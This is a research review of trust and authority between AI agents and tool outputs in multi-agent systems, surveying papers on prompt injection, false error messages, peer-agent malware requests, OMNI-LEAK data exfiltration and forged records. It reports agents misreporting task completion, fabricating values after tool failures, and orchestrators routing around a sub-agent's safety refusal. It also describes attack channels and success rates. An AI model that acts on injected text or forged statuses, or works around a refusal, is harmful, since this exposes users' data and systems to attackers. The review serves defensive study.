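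The constitution asks Claude to extend reasonable good faith to the agents it works with, as it would to colleagues, while staying guarded. Good faith affects how readily Claude believes a report, but it does not turn the report into an order. When the report is a list of hotels, what matters most is how much Claude believes it, and Anthropic leaves that to Claude's judgement.

### What the protocols and OWASP add

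The connection standards give less guidance on what a model should obey, because they govern messages between programs and not what a model does after reading them. The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients validate tool results before passing them to the model. Validation can confirm that a price is a number and a date is in the right format, but it can't detect that a hotel is missing from the results.

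In a notice attached to its official sample code, the Agent2Agent project warns developers to treat any agent outside their direct control as potentially untrusted, and everything it sends as untrusted input, including its agent card, messages and status updates. The warning depends on who controls the agent, so it applies to the bank's payment agent, which the bank runs, even though the travel company helped design it.

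OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, included "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The entry concerns messages that an attacker can forge, alter or replay because agents don't authenticate one another or protect what they send. Its remedies, which include encryption, mutual authentication and signed messages, would stop a stranger from posing as the booking firm but would not stop the booking firm itself from sending a misleading message.

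| Document | Request passed down to an agent | Tool output | Reply from another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025 | Sub-agent must keep to the scope the user agreed | No authority unless delegated | No role of its own; no authority if labelled as a tool message |
| Anthropic's constitution | Authority of an operator or user | Information | Information |
| Model Context Protocol specification | No ranking | Validate before the model reads it | Same as tool output, if the agent sits behind a tool server |
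| Agent2Agent sample-code notice | No ranking | Not covered | Untrusted if the agent is outside the developer's control |
| OWASP entry on inter-agent communication | Authenticate the sender and protect the message | Not covered | Authenticate the sender and protect the message |

### Requests down, replies up

These rules fit the asymmetry that Peters-Gill and colleagues describe, in which a request passed down to another agent carries a user's authority and the reply comes back as a tool result. This asymmetry is practical, because a hotel agent that treated "find quiet hotels near the river" as mere information would do nothing, and an orchestrator that obeyed its hotel agent would let the supplier direct the customer's trip.

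The trouble starts when text makes a round trip. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) writes the usual order of privilege as

sys ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool,

where ≻ means "outranks" and "history" is the earlier conversation. Suppose a hotel owner's description states that guests must pay for the whole stay in advance. The sentence reaches the orchestrator inside the hotel agent's reply, at tool rank. The orchestrator then asks the payment agent to charge the full amount, explaining that guests must pay in advance. The payment agent reads that request at user rank. Both models have ranked their own input correctly, and a hotel owner's sentence has still moved up from the bottom of one conversation to near the top of another.

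Under OpenAI's rules, quoted text has no authority even inside a user's message, so it would help if the orchestrator quoted the hotel's sentence and attributed it to the hotel. Orchestrators usually paraphrase instead, and then the payment agent can't tell the hotel's demand from the customer's request.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that no agent should have more authority than whoever delegated to it, and that messages should carry provenance, a record of where they came from. The first requirement would not prevent the advance payment, because the customer is entitled to pay in full, so the orchestrator and the payment agent can both have the authority to arrange it. Only provenance would show that the idea came from the hotel.

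Another proposal, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), arranges a system in five layers: people, the operating company, the orchestrator, sub-agents and, at the bottom, tools. The layers describe how the power to act passes down from a person, who should be able to trace and contest each action afterwards. They don't imply that a sub-agent's reply should outrank a tool's output. The hotel agent is above the tools but below the orchestrator, so its position gives it no authority over the orchestrator.

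Rules about authority protect the model that reads a message. After a handoff, though, the reply goes straight to a customer, who hasn't read the Model Spec and probably assumes the reply is the travel company's advice.

### Should every reply count as mere data?

The case for a strict rule is that even an honest agent's reply can contain anyone's text. The orchestrator sees one block of prose and often can't tell which sentences came from the booking firm. Under a rule that instructions in a reply never have authority, the orchestrator doesn't have to guess. The rule would still apply if the firm changed its model overnight or an attacker broke into its servers.

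The objection to treating tool outputs and agents' messages only as information is that many useful replies ask for something. A hotel agent may report that the search timed out and suggest a shorter range of dates, ask whether the customer wants one bed or two, or recommend booking by Friday because the price will rise. An orchestrator that recorded these replies as facts and did nothing about them would be of little use. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* formalizes the point by giving a message *m* read in a context *C* an instruction component, ψ_I(*m*, *C*), and a data component, ψ_D(*m*, *C*). The same tool response can have no instruction component in one context and imply a directive to share project details in another, so no label on the message could settle in advance whether it carries an instruction.

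Some replies should even stop the orchestrator from doing what the user asked. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test of how models handle conflicting instructions, gives the example of a system that requires an assistant to follow the decision of an authenticated permission checker. When the checker refuses, the assistant should refuse too, because the system's rules gave the checker that power. A document that merely claims to contain an authoritative decision gains no authority by appearing in a tool's response. The paper distinguishes between content supplied for a task and authority delegated to govern it.

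Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "data". The strict rule is unworkable if data means text that must never change what the orchestrator does. It works well if data means text that can give the orchestrator a reason to act only through the facts it reports, which is roughly what both OpenAI and Anthropic have written. Under this second meaning, the orchestrator retries a failed search because the customer wants a hotel and the first attempt failed. It doesn't send the customer's passport number to an unfamiliar address, even if a message tells it to, because nothing the customer wants requires it.

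This weaker rule is the better default, but it doesn't protect against false information. An attacker, or a supplier that earns a commission, can supply a false fact without giving any command. If the hotel agent falsely reports that the €110 hotel is full, the orchestrator will reasonably recommend the next cheapest, while still following only the customer's instructions. Ranking instructions by authority can't prevent this, because the hotel agent's reply contains no instruction.

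Developers can let useful requests through and keep out many unwanted ones by restricting what a reply may contain. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises them to pass on only specific structured fields from external inputs, such as a value from a fixed list. The hotel agent could then return a name, a price and one of a few agreed codes, including "timed out" and "needs number of beds". The orchestrator would have a set response to each code, and a hotel owner couldn't insert a paragraph of their own. OpenAI adds that this greatly reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The customer would also miss useful details, such as a warning that the rooms facing the river are above a nightclub.

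### A partner's agent under contract

The payment agent's authority is harder to determine than the hotel agent's, because the travel company needs the payment agent to make decisions. If the bank declines a card, the orchestrator should not argue with the decision.

The existing rules can handle a narrow version of this. As the developer, the travel company can instruct its orchestrator to accept the payment agent's decision on whether a charge may proceed. If the agent then declines the card and adds that the customer should apply for the bank's own credit card, the delegated authority covers only the refusal. It would also cover the recommendation if the company had simply written "follow the payment agent".

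Message roles give the developer little help in making such distinctions. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction's privilege as a level based on how much the system or its designer trusts the source, and notes that model developers fix the set of role labels during training. The travel company might reasonably want the bank's payment decisions to outrank the hotel agent's suggestions, which in turn should outrank text from hotel owners. All three would normally arrive as tool messages, so the company has to explain the ranking in its written instructions and rely on the model to apply it.

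The positions are reversed inside the payment agent if the bank writes its standing instructions. Under an order of authority like OpenAI's, the bank is then the developer and the travel company's orchestrator is only a user. If the bank later adds an instruction that conflicts with the agreed specification, the agent should follow the bank. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes how a model's output can reflect instructions from several companies that can't fully see one another's constraints. The travel company might learn of the bank's change only when bookings start to fail. A contract could require the bank to give notice, but neither the Model Spec nor the constitution gives a model a way to weigh a contract it hasn't been given.

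In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue or extra sales for OpenAI or other providers of language models as goals in their own right. The ban does not mention a booking firm's commission. OpenAI also lets developers favour their own products. In one example, the model should comply when a shop tells it not to bring up competitors and to steer customers towards the shop's own goods. The travel company could presumably agree to favour the booking firm's preferred hotels and write that into its instructions, subject to OpenAI's higher rules. The orchestrator would then be following a legitimate developer instruction. If the booking firm's agent instead dropped the €110 hotel without telling anyone, the travel company would not have authorised this, but the customer would see the same two hotels in either case.

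## Do models trust other agents more than tool outputs?

Published evidence doesn't show that models generally trust other agents more than tool outputs. Two attack studies allow a comparison, and their results differ. In one, more models obeyed a request from another agent than obeyed a retrieved document, while in the other, attacks through tool outputs succeeded more often than attacks through agents' messages. Neither study sent models the same text through both channels, so other things changed along with the source. Later experiments that kept the text fixed suggest that the answer depends on whether "trust" means believing a fact or following an instruction.

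### Requests from a peer agent

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*, tested whether 18 models would install malware on the machine running them. When a user sent the malicious request directly to an agent that could run commands, it worked on 17 models. When the agent came across the request in a document while answering an ordinary question, it worked on 15. When one agent read the poisoned document and passed the request to a second agent that could run commands, it worked on all 18.

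These percentages amount to 17 models for the direct request, 15 for the document and 18 for the peer agent. The peer agent's leads of one and three models are weak evidence of a real difference. If the channel made no difference and three models happened to respond differently to the document and the peer agent, all three would differ in the same direction one time in four.

Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if any of six prompts worked, so a model that failed on one prompt counts the same as one that failed on all six. Their appendix lists the outcome for each prompt, which allows a finer comparison, with 108 results per channel. An earlier version of the paper, which tested 17 models, had quite different figures.

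| | Direct request | Retrieved document | Peer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, models | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 14 of 17 (82.4%) |
| Current version, models | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |
| Current version, pairs of model and prompt | 80 of 108 (74%) | 63 of 108 (58%) | 88 of 108 (81%) |

The peer agent is the most effective attack channel in both versions, but the order of the other two is reversed. Claude 4 Sonnet resisted all three channels in the earlier version but complied with at least one prompt on each in the current version. The earlier text also contains stray percentages (46.2, 69.2 and 84.6) that would fit 6, 9 and 11 of 13 models and are probably left over from a smaller test.

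The models varied in ways the averages don't show. More prompts succeeded through the peer agent than through the document on nine of the 18 models, fewer on five, and the same number on four. Llama 3.3 followed none of the six prompts in the document but five of six from the peer agent, while Magistral Medium followed all six in the document but only four from the peer agent.

The result may also have causes other than trust in a peer. The called agent's developer had told it, in its standing instructions, that other agents would call on it to complete operations, and had given it no other job. In the example that Lupinacci and colleagues illustrate, the calling agent passed on the command without the suspicious wording that surrounded it in the document. A model might have obeyed because the request came from an agent, because its developer had told it to serve agents, or because the clearest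 warning signs were gone.

The request also went down the chain. Published rules usually give such a request a user's authority, so the direct request is arguably a fairer comparison than the document, and the counts for that comparison are 88 and 80 out of 108. Lupinacci and colleagues did not test whether a reply passed up to an orchestrator would have the same effect. In the travel assistant, their result is evidence about whether the payment agent would act on a bad request from the orchestrator, but it is little evidence about whether the orchestrator would act on a bad reply from the hotel agent.

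The peer agent's request became the least effective of the three attacks when the called agent had a more restricted tool. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated the test on three models with a tool meant only for checking whether another computer was reachable. The direct and document attacks still worked on all three models, but the peer agent's request failed on all of them because the called agent used only the address in it. The request succeeded again when they substituted a tool with more options.

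### Tool outputs and messages in a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy tried 14 types of attack on their six-agent system and counted any action outside an agent's permitted scope as a success. Attacks through tool outputs succeeded in 43% of attempts, attacks through agents' messages in 31%, attacks on the orchestrator's coordination in 28%, and attacks typed in by the user in 19%.

Attacks through tool outputs seem consistently more successful than attacks through messages. The four tool attacks had success rates of 38% to 48%, compared with 26% to 36% for the four message attacks.

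However, each figure is again the highest of three models' rates. Paul and Nandy don't report error margins, the separate rates or which model produced each figure, so the tool figures and the message figures could come from different models. They also used different texts for each type of attack and rewrote those that failed in early rounds so that they would get past the target agent's instructions. Some of the gap may reflect how well they rewrote the texts.

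Paul and Nandy also leave it unclear where a message attack begins. In their threat model, the attacker controls content that agents read but not the agents themselves, yet they describe one of the message attacks, response poisoning, as the work of an already compromised agent. The ranking could reverse depending on how this ambiguity is resolved.

Poisoned documents compromised an agent in 48% of attempts, and response poisoning succeeded in 36%. Whether agents' messages are more persuasive than tool outputs depends on what the 36% covers. If it covers the whole attack, including compromising the sending agent with a poisoned document, the receiving agent must have obeyed 0.36 ÷ 0.48 = 75% of the poisoned messages it received. Messages would then be considerably more persuasive than tool outputs. If Paul and Nandy instead began every attempt with a compromised sender, the receiving agent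 obeyed only 36% of the time, and messages were less persuasive.

### Four defences and their effects

Paul and Nandy then added four defences, first separately and then together:

- Signing: each message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it, and the receiving agent quarantines unsigned messages.
- Sanitising: a filter checks the structure and length of everything that enters or leaves an agent and looks for instructions.
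- Tool limits: the infrastructure restricts each agent to the tools its role requires, whatever its prompt says.
- Monitoring: a detector compares the traffic between agents with the expected pattern and flags departures from it.

| Entry point | Prompts only | Signing | Sanitising | Tool limits | Monitoring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 19% | 8.4% | 19% | 14% | 3.8% |
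| Tool outputs | 43% | 43% | 9.5% | 34% | 38% | 4.6% |
| Agents' messages | 31% | 2.8% | 31% | 31% | 24% | 1.2% |
| Orchestrator's coordination | 28% | 18% | 22% | 16% | 4.5% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defenses together cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting the last column by the number of attack types in each group gives about 3.2%, and they don't explain the difference. Either figure would be a large improvement. The defenses added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second workflow, and the filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content.

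One puzzling result is that signing cut message attacks by 91%, even though a compromised agent can sign its own messages. Perhaps the record of contributors caused most of the reduction, or many of the test attacks relied on forged messages.

The filter cut tool attacks from 43% to 9.5% but left message attacks unchanged at 31%, even though it also inspects messages between agents. This is also odd, because a detector that recognises instructions in a tool's output should catch at least some of them in a message.

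The tests also used a fixed set of attack texts. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the defences might do better, and cite a review in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences.

### What could reconcile the two studies

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the studies count success. Lupinacci and colleagues' headline figures give the share of models that failed at least once in six prompts, while Paul and Nandy give the share of attempts that worked. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in six is

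1 − (1 − *p*)⁶.

With Paul and Nandy's rates, this gives about 89% for agents' messages and 97% for tool outputs. Real attempts on the same model aren't independent, so these numbers only illustrate how a rule that counts any success pushes every channel's rate towards 100% and shrinks the differences between channels.

The direction a message travels probably matters too. Lupinacci and colleagues sent a request down to an agent whose job was to carry out requests. Paul and Nandy's message attacks include replies that reach the orchestrator, which has less reason to obey them. Both results could be true if models obey requests from above more readily than instructions in replies from below, roughly as they are meant to under the rules.

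The attacks also differed. Lupinacci and colleagues' attacks all aimed to install malware. Paul and Nandy's message group includes an attack that sends the receiving agent so much text that it can no longer see its own instructions, which has little to do with trust in the sender. In an experiment on a single robot-controlling agent, *When Prompts Control Robots (2026)* compared text sent directly to the agent with text in the robot's observations. For four of five attack strategies, the channel changed the success rate by at most 10 percentage points.

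Differences in model generation explain less of the conflict between the two studies. Both tested GPT-4o, and in Lupinacci and colleagues' appendix the peer agent had almost no advantage on that model. GPT-4o obeyed four of six prompts from the peer agent, three of six in the document and four of six sent directly.

Model generation matters more when applying either result today. *Beyond Sycophancy (2026)* tested how firmly models committed to a moral position depending on who was said to hold it. GPT-4o committed to the position 90% of the time when the prompt presented it as the model's own earlier judgement, and 29% of the time when the prompt presented it as a third party's suggestion. Attribution had much smaller effects on five newer models. The strongest models of 2026 also resist most injected instructions from any source, which limits how much their resistance can differ between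 channels.

### The same wrong answer under different labels

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, came closest to comparing an agent with a tool directly. They had a model answer questions from supplied passages after reading a draft by another model. To compare labels, they kept only questions that the first model answered correctly by itself and that the draft answered wrongly. They then showed the first model the same draft labelled as a teammate's, labelled as an unverified tool's, or with no source given.

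| Receiving model | No draft | Teammate's draft | Unverified tool's draft | Unlabelled draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.6% | 26.6% | 25.0% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.6% | 15.6% | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 8.6% |

The percentages are the share of questions on which the model's answer became wrong. Across the three models, answers became wrong on 30 of 198 questions with the teammate label and 27 of 198 with the tool label. Gong and colleagues found no significant difference between any two labels. Telling GPT-4o mini that the evidence took precedence over a teammate's draft barely helped, and its answers still became wrong on 25% of the questions.

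The content of the draft had a much larger effect than its label. Gong and colleagues examined 82 cases from their main experiment in which a message had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In 77 of them, the new answer matched the wrong answer in the message. Some models cited the correct passage in their reasoning but still gave the other model's answer.

The design should have made a difference easy to find, because the tool label included the word "unverified" and the teammate label did not. But there were only 64 to 70 questions per model, and Kimi changed its answer so rarely that a real effect could have gone unnoticed. The labels were also just words in a prompt, and the drafts contained ordinary mistakes, not injected instructions.

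Ordinary mistakes may matter more for what a user ends up reading. Gong and colleagues' results suggest that if the hotel agent wrongly reported that the €110 hotel was full, labelling the report as a database's output would not make the orchestrator noticeably less likely to accept it.

*Labels, Sources and Routes (2026)* found a more reassuring result when it presented the same proposed answer as either the model's own or another assistant's. Models corrected every wrong answer under both labels, though they rated the answer slightly higher when told it was their own. The experiment did not include a tool label. The models were also judging a proposed answer, which may make them more critical than they are when they receive a draft as part of their work.

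### When the text contains instructions

Labels had a clearer effect in an experiment on instructions. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) put agents in charge of life support for four crew members in a simulated lunar habitat. After a period of normal operation, one tool began returning text that argued against the duty to keep humans alive, alongside its accurate readings. Within each version of the attack, Habdank kept the text byte-identical and mainly changed how the agent's standing instructions described the channel.

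| Model | Agent's own commission | Message from a peer | Unverified text, not an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 6 of 6 complied | 7 of 18 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16 of 16 complied | 10 of 19 | 4 of 17 |

Both models were more likely to comply when the channel belonged to a peer agent than when they had been told not to take orders from it. This is some evidence that labeling a source as an agent makes models more likely to comply. But it doesn't show how a peer compares with an ordinary tool, because developers seldom warn a model not to take orders from its hotel database. If the channel had been described neutrally, the compliance rate might have been much closer to the rate for the peer.

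Habdank also chose attacks that had worked in earlier trials, largely against Grok, so the rates don't represent attacks in general. Newer models mostly did better. GPT-6 almost never began a shutdown under conditions where GPT-5.6 almost always did, but Grok 4.7 still complied every time the text came as work it had commissioned.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller change of label in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* and found a smaller effect. They gave models 450 tasks in which the agent had to choose its next action, and marked the same statement as coming from either a trusted or an untrusted source. Changing the marker changed what the model did in 5.4% of cases when the statement competed with the right action, and in 1.7% when it supported that action.

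Liao and colleagues also scored how strongly the models favoured the right action, based on the probabilities the models assigned to its words. A competing statement lowered the score by about 2.1 when marked as trusted and by 1.1 when marked as untrusted, so the warning removed only about half of the statement's influence.

Models may respond more to being told whether a source has authority than to being told what kind of source it is. "Teammate" and "tool" are kinds of source, while "your commission" and "not an order" indicate what the model should do with the text. This would explain why there was a large effect in Habdank's experiment and none in Gong and colleagues', but it is a guess, because the two experiments also differ in their models, tasks and type of message.

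### An experiment that would isolate the source

A direct test would give an orchestrator the same reply twice, once as the output of a hotel database and once as the reply of a hotel agent. The customer's request, the available tools and the place of the reply in the conversation would all stay the same. For a message *m*, the quantity of interest is

Δ(*m*) = P(the model acts on *m* | agent) − P(the model acts on *m* | tool),

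which is positive if the model trusts the agent more. The experiment would need at least two kinds of message, such as a false statement that the €110 hotel is full and a request to recommend a particular hotel first. Gong and colleagues' results suggest that Δ is close to zero for the false statement. For the request, no published study appears to have measured it with the channel's stated authority held constant.

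The experimenter would have to specify whether a tool's text means its description or its output. In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) placed identical malicious text in different parts of the input to ten open-weight models. In the five models built for agent work, the text succeeded 53.3% of the time in a tool's description and 6.7% in a tool's output. If the same text succeeded 30% of the time in another agent's reply, the models would seem to trust agents less than tool descriptions but more than tool outputs.

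Syed and Yasaei did not test messages from other agents, but their controls would suit an experiment that did. For example, they found that models obeyed the same text in a user's message much more often when the models had tools to call. An experiment comparing agents' messages with tool outputs should therefore offer the same tools in both conditions.

A fair comparison must also control for order. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions and varied only how the instructions arrived. When both instructions were in one message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the cases where they chose one. When the instructions came in separate messages, the later one won in 16 of the 26 configurations tested. If the hotel agent's reply always arrived after the database's output, an apparent preference for agents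 could be a preference for whatever came last.

Laddha and colleagues also found that a message's formal role and its written label can pull apart. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, an operator's policy won less often in the real system message than as labelled text in a user's message. This was true of all 26 configurations, by between 6 and 49 percentage points. The experiment should therefore vary the two separately:

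| | Label names a tool | Label names an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sent as a tool message | Ordinary tool output | Agent called as a tool |
| Sent as a user message | Tool output pasted in by the developer | Agent's reply pasted in by the developer |

The top row matters most for an orchestrator that calls its agents as tools, because an agent's reply and a tool's output then reach the model in the same role. Only the name and the label distinguish them, and text can imitate a label. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion (2026)* found that plain statements about who was speaking changed which speaker a model attributed the text to. Across 1,000 attempts, attacks succeeded more often the more strongly the model attributed the injected text to a user. If the experiment showed that models obey agents more readily than tools, an attacker could try to get the same advantage by adding a statement to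 a tool's output that it came from an agent. The label would help a defender only if the harness attached it in a form that the content couldn't copy.

Such a comparison would also need more runs than most of these studies had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point gap, like that between Paul and Nandy's 43% and 31%, it would need about 250 independent runs for each source. For a 5-point gap around a rate of 28%, it would need about 1,260 for each. Testing the same items under both labels could reduce these numbers, but Habdank's comparison had fewer than 20 episodes in each condition.

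## Can one component's reports redirect the whole system?

In published tests, one false report can redirect a whole system. In experiments on models from 2024, a web page that imitated an error message got agent systems to run an attacker's program in about half to three-quarters of attempts, depending on the framework. Those experiments measured hidden actions, not wrong answers. Later tests on commercial products found wrong answers that reached the user, but these came from forged records rather than false error messages.

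### Data and metadata

Triedman and colleagues distinguish between data and metadata. The orchestrator puts data, such as hotel names, into its answer and uses metadata, such as status reports and error messages, to decide what to do next.

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a system that coordinates unreliable coding agents and reduces their reports to five statuses: blocked, more work needed, done, infeasible and error. Whoever writes the status strongly influences the next step. In the travel assistant, "blocked" might lead the orchestrator to try another agent, "done" to move on to payment, and "infeasible" to tell the customer that no hotel fits.

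A false status report can redirect a system without containing a command. Suppose a hotel's listing includes a false notice that its rates are in a file that a different agent has to open. The orchestrator needs the rates to help the customer find a hotel, so it has the other agent open the file. It has followed only the customer's instructions, and it would have done the same if the notice had been true.

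Nothing in the text itself separates data from metadata. For example, "The €110 hotel is full" is both information for the user and a reason to stop searching. The harness gives the model both web pages and real errors as text, so a page can imitate an error. If a sub-agent repeats the fake error in its report, the orchestrator receives it as a finding from an agent it relies on, which is another instance of the confused deputy problem.

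Operators can't simply have the orchestrator ignore metadata, because models need it to report failures honestly. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested what agents do when a tool fails. They made up a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response explicitly indicated the failure.

Status reports are often wrong even when nobody is attacking the system. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), Advani studied agents that reported completing a task when the system's records showed they had not. The rate of false success was 44% to 52% in some customer-service settings but 3% in settings where an independent process could verify the agent's actions. Other differences between the settings may explain part of this gap, but it still supports the remedy in *Mostly Automatic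 Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, where a separate check tests the work whenever an agent reports that it is done.

### False errors in three agent frameworks

In March 2025, Triedman and colleagues tested false errors on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building agent systems. They used four models, though only the two OpenAI models worked with CrewAI. A user asked the system to look at a web page, and the page returned a false error. The attack succeeded if the system then ran the attacker's program. Each model's success rate is based on about 60 runs, with ten runs for each combination of two request wordings and three error styles.

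| Framework | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Printed average | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator with a task ledger | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 58% | 67% |
| AutoGen, orchestrator without a ledger | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 64% | 70% |
| AutoGen, round robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 58% | 77% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | – | – | 53% | 53% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 45% | 49% |

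The paper's headline range of 45% to 64% comes from the printed averages, most of which don't equal the plain means of the models' rates. The round-robin average of 58% is lower than all four rates it is supposed to summarise, so no weighting could produce it. AutoGen's averages for the web attack were probably swapped with those for a different attack, which used a file on the user's computer, because each attack's plain means (67%, 70% and 77% for the web attack) match the averages printed for the other. If so, the web attack worked better than the headline range suggests.

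Older templates for indirect prompt injection succeeded in only 0% to 1% of runs where Triedman and colleagues tried them. This is not an even comparison between injected commands and false errors, because the older templates came from other research, while the false errors were written for this kind of system. Direct requests are a more useful comparison. When a user openly asked for the harmful program, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it, but systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of attempts with the false error. The model could evidently recognise the danger in a plain request, but an agent told to open a file as part of a routine task may have had less chance to notice it.

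The attack sometimes succeeded about as often as the system's ordinary tasks did. Systems using Gemini 1.5 Pro successfully read a harmless web page 86% of the time, and when they used AutoGen's task ledger, attacks from a malicious page succeeded 88% of the time. When one page held both the false error and the program, the attack's average success rates against AutoGen fell to between 19% and 22%.

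Round-robin systems were also vulnerable, even though no orchestrator chooses the next agent. Each agent can see part of what the others have done, so a false error can still change what an agent does on its turn. A fixed call order was therefore not enough protection when one of the agents could run code.

Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) studied an earlier kind of attack, in which each agent repeats injected instructions to the next. According to Triedman and colleagues' summary, these attacks led systems using GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time. A false error can spread without copying itself if the orchestrator passes the work on.

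### Refusals that did not stop the work

Some systems carried on even after one of their agents had flagged the danger. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write a harmful program. The agent that read files then wrote one, with a note not to run it, and a third agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent put warnings inside the code but reported success to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator then told it to run the code. Triedman and colleagues took these examples from their logs and didn't report how common such failures were.

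A sub-agent's refusal is also metadata, and an orchestrator that works around failures may treat it much like a search timeout and look for another agent. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern when the user's own request was harmful. In one example, a sub-agent refused a task and the orchestrator passed it to another, which completed it. In another example, the orchestrator noticed the harm, but the sub-agent saw only a small, innocent-looking step and carried it out.

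Making every refusal final would have stopped the AutoGen run, but it would also mean a third-party component could block any job by refusing it. The booking firm's agent might cite safety as its reason for not searching for hotels that pay no commission. A more workable rule would stop the task when an agent refuses on safety grounds and let a person decide whether to try another agent.

### OMNI-LEAK and access control

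Access controls can fail in a similar way, because they check who is using the system but not who originated an action. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested an orchestrator with two sub-agents, one that answered questions from a staff database and one that sent emails. The database had a public table and a private one that contained social security numbers. The database agent could read the private table only when the user had permission, so an attacker without permission could not get the numbers by asking for them.

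The attacker instead planted text in the public table. When someone with permission to see the private numbers asked an ordinary question that retrieved this text, the database agent could fetch those numbers and tell the orchestrator to have them emailed out. The access controls worked as designed, since the user was allowed to see the data.

Naik and colleagues ran each of five models 3,000 times. They measured the expected number of user queries for each successful leak:

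*E* = total runs ÷ runs with a leak, rounded up.

The table gives their results for an attacker who didn't know how the database was laid out. Each cell lists the results for the small, medium and large databases, in that order.

| Model | Queries per leak | User's question answered correctly under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7, 7, 9 | 87%, 76%, 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18, 20, 14 | 76%, 64%, 66% |
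| GPT-4.1 | 42, 34, 56 | 78%, 65%, 65% |
| o4-mini | No leaks | 90%, 84%, 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | 95%, 95%, 95% |

Even a low rate can matter in a busy system. Naik and colleagues note that one leak per 500 queries could expose a company of 100 people within five days, which implies about one query per person per day. At that rate, the chance of at least one leak in 500 queries is

1 − (1 − 1/500)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

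This assumes that every query comes from an authorized user and retrieves the planted text, so the real risk for most companies would be lower.

The planted text affected the models' visible answers as well as causing hidden data leaks. Without an attack, the models answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly. On the medium database, Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in about 5% of runs but failed to answer the user's question in 36%. o4-mini leaked nothing in these tests, yet its accuracy on the large database fell from 100% to 76%. An attack that stole nothing could still spoil the answer, which might alert the user that something was wrong. Scoring relied on exact keywords, so some of the failures may have been sensible refusals or warnings.

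Claude Sonnet 4 withstood every version of the email attack. It did less well in a set-up without an email agent, where the planted text was meant to get private data copied into the public table. It failed there about once in 78 queries on the small database, once in 450 on the medium one and once in 500 on the large one. Naik and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have made it wary of suspicious email addresses in particular.

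The sub-agents' model mattered more than the orchestrator's. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini running the sub-agents, the system leaked once every 6 to 16 queries. With the models swapped, it never leaked in four of six conditions and took at least 84 queries to leak in the other two. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted instruction, which removed signs that might have warned the orchestrator. Peters-Gill and colleagues later gave each agent stricter controls and saw no leaks, but in only five trials.

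### False data in the final answer

The best evidence about what users read comes from a test with false data. In November 2026, Wang and Mannby tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on 180 questions about fictional events (*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, 2026). The answers were in a folder of files, and the researchers added forged records without removing the genuine one. Each forgery had two signs a careful reader could spot: it was older than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

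The orchestrators, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, sometimes read the files themselves and sometimes had to rely on a sub-agent's report. The weaker sub-agents were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Equally strong sub-agent reads them | Weaker sub-agent reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, a false expert note | 1 of 180 wrong | 0 of 180 | 20 of 180 |
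| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 75 of 180 |
| Codex, a false expert note | 0 of 180 | 1 of 180 | 44 of 180 |

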